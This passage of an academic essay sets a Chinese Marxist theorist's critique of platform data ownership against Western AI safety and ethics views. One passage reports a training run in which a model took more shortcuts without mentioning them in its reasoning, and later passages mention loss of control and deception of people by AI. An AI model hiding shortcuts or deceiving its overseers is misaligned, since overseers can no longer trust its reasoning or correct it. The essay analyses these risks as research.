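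"Utopian" therefore seems a fairer word than "reformist", at least in the Marxist sense of a scheme that describes a better society but not how to reach it. As an alternative, Yuan points to what Yuan sees as "mature" relations of production in China, where public ownership is officially the mainstay of the economy.

### Data rights and public capital in China

Chinese policymakers have had to address practical questions that Lan leaves open. In December 2022 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued twenty measures on data. These set out separate rights to hold data, to process and use them, and to trade in the resulting products, without settling who owns the data outright. For instance, a hospital might hold patients' records while a software firm has the right to process them and sell a forecast of flu cases.

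Dividing the rights suits general data in one respect, because many people contribute to the pool and many can use it at once. Chin (2023) makes a related point in *Right to Data Access in the Digital Era*, describing data as a form of knowledge even though people often treat them as a commodity. But the government's policy aims to grow the economy by circulating data, partly through markets, while Lan wants to stop companies from appropriating what users make together. A successful data market could even give companies more to appropriate.

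Circulation has been difficult too. Duan Litao and Li Haijian (端利涛, 李海舰, 2025), in *数据供给、流通与应用逻辑*, find that those who control data in China are unwilling or afraid to open them, or don't know how. They blame unclear rights, weak protection of interests, security risks, and lagging technology and institutions. Their solution centres on rights of use and has different rules for different kinds of data. The government would build a common base for public data, and companies would exchange their data directly. Personal data would need new authorisation each time they circulated, and the people concerned might receive a share of the revenue. Lan's essays contain nothing this specific, but Duan and Li would leave companies in control of most commercial data, the arrangement Lan objects to.

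Pooling data also gives more power to whoever runs the pool. *Data communism (2024)*, an article in *Big Data & Society*, describes how China has gradually come to treat data as a quasi-public good, and links this to the Communist Party's growing authority over how data are allocated. Wayne Wei Wang (2023), in *China's digital transformation*, examines the digitalisation of Chinese public services, including digital identity, and finds that the use of social data in these services has an exclusionary side as well as a positive one.

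Lan's own theory makes the surveillance objection harder to dismiss. In the work on digital biopolitics, Lan describes a power to predict and steer a whole population, and whoever owns the data has that power. A ministry that took over WeChat's records could identify the organisers of a strike at least as easily as Tencent could, and it would have the police as well. The best reply is that "collaborative sharing" returns the network to its participants, not to a ministry. Engineers could keep the data on separate servers that run only approved queries, and a law could bar police access. Lan would need to add such rules, because changing who owns the data doesn't create them.

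Zhao, Gao and Yang (2024), in *The Innovative Development of Digital Public Capital*, do name an owner. They cite Lan's 2018 article among works that treat digital capital as a new form of capital, and they define "digital public capital" as public capital that operates in the digital economy. It would include new investment in digital industries and the digital upgrading of traditional public firms. They propose that it take the leading role, with private digital capital continuing alongside it.

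Zhao and colleagues also supply some of the evidence on concentration that Lan's essays lack. In 2021, five platform companies made up 51.7% of the market value of China's hundred largest internet firms. Apart from network and communications infrastructure, Zhao and colleagues find public capital in the digital field "almost invisible". This doesn't fit well with Yuan's picture of mature socialist relations of production, and it gives little support to Zhao and colleagues' own claim that private digital capital will inevitably become public under China's system. They add that digital public capital involves no exploitation, but a courier on a publicly owned platform could still have low pay and impossible deadlines.

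Pun Ngai (2025), in *China's Deepening Infrastructural Capitalism*, doubts that China's model is an alternative to capitalism. In Pun's account, the Chinese state builds railways, economic zones, digital platforms and AI systems that help both state and private capital accumulate. Pun sees China and the United States as rivals within one capitalist system, mirroring each other in the race for AI and data. Pun therefore looks to workers for change, including those in factories and warehouses as well as on platforms.

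Pun's article offers an explanation for the pattern that Zhao and colleagues report, in which public networks carry private platforms, but it is short and theoretical and doesn't measure how far public investment benefits workers or companies. It also challenges the contrast in Lan's 2021 essay between a China that is building socialism and a West in decline. Lan's proposal could still hold, because users might have a claim to share their data whether or not China is socialist. But it would then be a demand on Chinese platforms too, and Lan hasn't said so plainly.

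### Algorithms and computing power

Sharing data might also reduce the power of AI companies less than Lan hopes. Wen Xu lists computing power, algorithms and data as the three core elements in the production of large models. A cooperative with access to all of WeChat's data would still need computing power and algorithms to build its own large model.

This matters most for the idea of simulating a socialist outcome, because someone has to own and run the machines that do it. Data are still important, since every large model learns from them. It also doesn't affect Lan's argument about platforms, whose power doesn't depend on having the most capable AI.

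Lan could extend the principle of sharing to algorithms fairly easily, because they draw on a common stock of published science and people can copy them at almost no cost. Computing power is harder to share, because a chip training one group's model can't train another's at the same time. A society that shared its chips would have to decide who uses them and for how long. Yang and Guo mention public investment in computing power as one way to free digital commons from dependence on large companies' infrastructure. For computing power, something like digital public capital may be more useful than shared data, provided the public has a say in what the machines are used for.

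## Where Lan parts from Western views of AI risk and AI ethics

Public ownership of computing power would settle who gives an AI system its orders, but many Western researchers doubt that the most capable systems will reliably follow them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than a hundred experts wrote under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunction and wider effects on society. Misuse includes asking a model for help with a biological weapon. Malfunctions range from an invented fact in a medical answer to loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, and the report concluded in February 2026 that existing systems were not yet capable of it.

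Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants governments to act early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes laws that would make leading developers assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their laboratories. The laws would let governments block dangerous training, and might also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and his proposals would leave the companies privately owned.

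Western writers on AI ethics more often start with someone a system has already treated badly, such as a woman whose job application a biased program rejects. They ask whether she agreed to the use of her data, whether she can challenge the decision and who is responsible for it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, turns many of these concerns into law. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and regulates "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the main law on privacy and consent. AI ethics and AI risk overlap in the Act, which also has rules for the most powerful general-purpose models and mentions problems of control in its preamble.

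Lan doesn't answer either position directly. In the essays on collectivity and the digital scorched earth, Lan argues with philosophers and other Marxists, and doesn't discuss European AI law or alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Lan's theory still conflicts with both positions, but these conflicts are inferences from the theory.

### Whether the danger lies in the owner or the system

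Lan treats intelligent algorithms as part of a new relation between capital and labour. On this view, an algorithm that gives couriers impossible deadlines may be working as its owner intended. Alignment researchers worry instead about systems that do something their owners don't want.

Google described such a case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Hidden shortcuts are far less serious than an escape, but they show that owning a system doesn't guarantee control of it. Google owned the model and the computers and still got behaviour that it didn't want and could less easily see. A cooperative that made the same mistake would presumably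 get the same result.

Common ownership therefore wouldn't fix a misaligned model, but it could affect how long people test the model and whether they release it. Lan's approach is more useful on these questions, because commercial rivalry gives companies a reason to hurry. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is good evidence that a leading company expected competitive pressure, but it doesn't show that the company had ever given in to it.

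Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) explain the pressure with a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team in the model chooses how careful to be, and more care slows it down. Only one team can win, so a team that is slightly behind is tempted to be less careful. The danger grows when the teams are more hostile to one another and, less obviously, when they know more about each other's progress. The model leaves out some restraints on real companies, which can lose customers or be held liable in court after a bad release.

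The teams in this model could also be state laboratories, which might race just as hard, and Lan's remedy wouldn't stop them. The Fudan philosopher Wang Xingfu observes that safety had already become marginal at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where governments gave priority to competition and development. A public owner can also be careless without a commercial rival. Soviet reactor designers knew from 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly raise a reactor's power, but they hadn't corrected the flaw when Chernobyl exploded in 1986. Outside inspectors of the kind Amodei proposes would be useful under public or private ownership.

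But inspection of this kind would not address Lan's main complaint. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* listed market concentration as a risk, largely because a single fault in a widely used model could disrupt many sectors at once. Lan would object to a monopoly even if its model never failed. A model perfectly aligned with the company's aims might even get more out of couriers than a faulty one.

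Wang adds that if people can't agree on how AI should develop, politics will hardly guarantee its alignment, even if alignment is technically possible. Wang also fears that politicians and technology oligarchs will use AI to rule more cruelly. A dictator whose AI follows his orders has solved the alignment problem in the narrow sense. Whether AI does what its controller wants and whose aims it serves are therefore separate questions that both need answers, and ownership bears directly only on the second.

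### What individual rights can protect

European data law gives many of its protections to individuals, who can refuse consent, see their records or object to a decision. Lan's criticism of individualism gives reason to distrust this approach. Lan calls individual freedom and autonomy the finest legacies of the Enlightenment, but argues that digital capitalism has pushed individualism to an extreme. Lan also objects that people now imagine solidarity only as a kind of contract in which each party weighs its own interests. An app's consent form fits that description, since it is an agreement between one user and one company about data whose value comes from millions of users.

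The American legal scholar Salomé Viljoen reaches a similar conclusion without Marx's theory of value. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), Viljoen distinguishes the "vertical" relation between a user and a company from the "horizontal" relations among people who resemble one another in some way. For example, someone might upload a photograph of a tattoo, and officials might use a model trained on such pictures to detain a stranger with a similar tattoo as a suspected gang member. The stranger never had a chance to refuse, even if the person who uploaded the photograph consented to everything.

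Genetics offers some of the clearest evidence. In *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (2018), Yaniv Erlich and colleagues used a database of 1.28 million people to estimate that about 60% of searches for people of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. Such a match is often enough to start working out who someone is. That same year, Californian police identified the Golden State Killer through relatives' DNA. Refusing to join a database offers little protection when a distant cousin has already joined. DNA is an extreme case because relatives share it, but a shop makes the same kind of inference when it guesses what one customer wants from what similar customers bought.

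Individual rights are still more useful than Lan's argument suggests. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to tell drivers more about automated decisions that affected them. The drivers relied on their personal rights under the GDPR, but a union supported them, and what they learned could help other drivers too. The AI Act also goes beyond individual rights by requiring developers of high-risk systems to look for bias whether or not anyone complains. But neither law gives drivers or job applicants a joint say in how a company uses the pooled data.

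Viljoen wants public institutions to provide that say, and rejects treating data as property that each person can sell. This is close to Lan's call to share general data, but Viljoen doesn't need to show that users are workers. Viljoen's argument also doesn't depend on private ownership, because the officials in the tattoo example work for the state. It allows collecting data for good purposes, such as records of household water use that could help a city share its supply fairly in a drought.

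Individuals would still need rights if users made decisions collectively. A majority could vote to open a DNA database to the police, and the minority would need protection from the other users as well as from the company. Lan's distrust of individualism makes this problem easy to overlook.

### How people lose their agency

In the essay on the digital scorched earth, Lan argues that people move only along paths that a platform's algorithms have "predicted and planned". Lan also quotes Jonathan Crary on the common illusion that we are nothing without the internet. In this account, the platform needs its users and steers them because their attention and data are profitable.

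Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe almost the reverse process in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and states have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can fill these roles more cheaply, people may still vote and choose what to buy, but with less influence over governments and companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens.

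This can happen without any AI system plotting against anyone, as each company or ministry replaces a few more people because its rivals are doing so or because the machines do the work better. The changes reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to influence laws and culture, and a weaker public is less able to resist. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become permanent, so they class it as an existential risk.

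The two accounts imply different remedies. On Lan's account, users have power they aren't using, because a large enough boycott would hurt a platform by soon cutting off its supply of fresh data. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI gradually removes that power, in which case a boycott by people whom the economy no longer needs would achieve very little. Common ownership could still help by giving those people an income that doesn't depend on their labour. But a socialist ministry that relied on AI planners might also stop depending on its citizens, a serious problem for Lan's idea of using AI to simulate a socialist outcome.

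The evidence for Lan's account is mixed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Over three months around the 2020 American election, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. Ranking clearly affects attention, but whether it affects what people believe is less clear, and three months may be too short to tell.

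*Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly a forecast, so nobody can test it in the same way. The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy. It had strong institutions before it found the oil, and it puts much of the income into a publicly owned fund. Norway's example gives some support to Lan's case for common ownership, but only where citizens can already hold the owner to account.

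Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue make a Chinese version of the argument in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*. They describe "reverse value alignment", in which people take on values from AI systems. It begins with deception, continues as people hand over authority and ends in a "reverse colonisation". In their account, power passes to the AI system rather than to the company that owns it, which on this point puts them closer to Kulveit and colleagues than to Lan.

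### Why the divide is not China against the West

In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi* (a different publication from *Qiusuo*, which carried Lan's essay on the scorched earth), published an essay that warned of losing control of AI. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* said that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is evidence that the concern isn't only Western, though it doesn't establish what the government will do.

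Chinese scholars had discussed the danger earlier. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) describes Chinese and Western scientists and officials in Shanghai nodding gravely as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI might soon surpass humanity, though Dong thinks the apparent consensus hides a paradox. *AI 时代的数智治理* (Chen Yun 陈云, 2026) combines this fear with criticism of owners much like Lan's. Chen borrows the Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis's picture of users as "cloud serfs" who supply data without pay, and also asks whether AI might one day push humans aside. Lan's theory is compatible with holding both views.

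Other Chinese scholars are more worried about too much regulation. In *中國人工智能立法*, the legal scholar Sun Xiaoxia (孫笑俠, 2026) argues that "risk anxiety" should not dominate Chinese AI law. Sun thinks many AI systems are dangerous because their abilities exceed their capacity for sound judgement, and criticizes the EU AI Act for classifying systems mainly by where people use them. This criticism is fair for the Act's list of high-risk uses but overlooks its separate rules for powerful general-purpose models. Sun would put human judgement ahead of efficiency in courts and schools, but let efficiency come first in industry.

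Lan's sources are also largely Western. Lan's account of platforms draws on Nick Srnicek and Jodi Dean, and the phrase "scorched earth" comes from Crary. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias (2019), who work in Britain and the United States, argue in *The Costs of Connection* that companies appropriate human life through data much as colonisers appropriated land. They see both the United States and China as centres of this "data colonialism", which fits Lan's list of dominant platforms better than Chen Jian's view that the colonisers are purely Western. Fuchs, Arslan and Allmer share Lan's hope for a digital form of socialism in *Critical Perspectives on Digital Capitalism*.

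In the 2024 essay *Foreign Marxism Research from the Perspective of China's Independent Knowledge System*, Lan asks scholars who borrow foreign ideas to start from Chinese problems and use a Chinese vocabulary, rejecting both wholesale copying and wholesale refusal. Lan compares forcing Western concepts onto China to cutting one's feet to fit the shoes. Lan applies this rule to the Japanese Marxist Kohei Saito, who proposes a "degrowth communism" of voluntary restraint, and judges the proposal clearly unsuitable for China.

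The rule is a sensible warning against importing theory carelessly, but it also requires foreign theory to serve China's national goals, and a theory could fail that test and still be true. Lan says that foreign Marxism is valuable because it exposes the contradictions of contemporary Western capitalism, which leaves unclear how it applies to Chinese companies. But starting from Chinese problems, as the rule demands, would require Lan to test Dean's argument about YouTube on Chinese video platforms, using what their creators earn.

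In the essay, Lan also finds a "utopian" element in foreign Marxists' visions of communism, including those of Badiou and Agamben, whom Lan translated. Lan writes that new concepts alone can't shake the foundations of capitalism. The same objection applies to Lan's own hope that new algorithms will recover surplus data.
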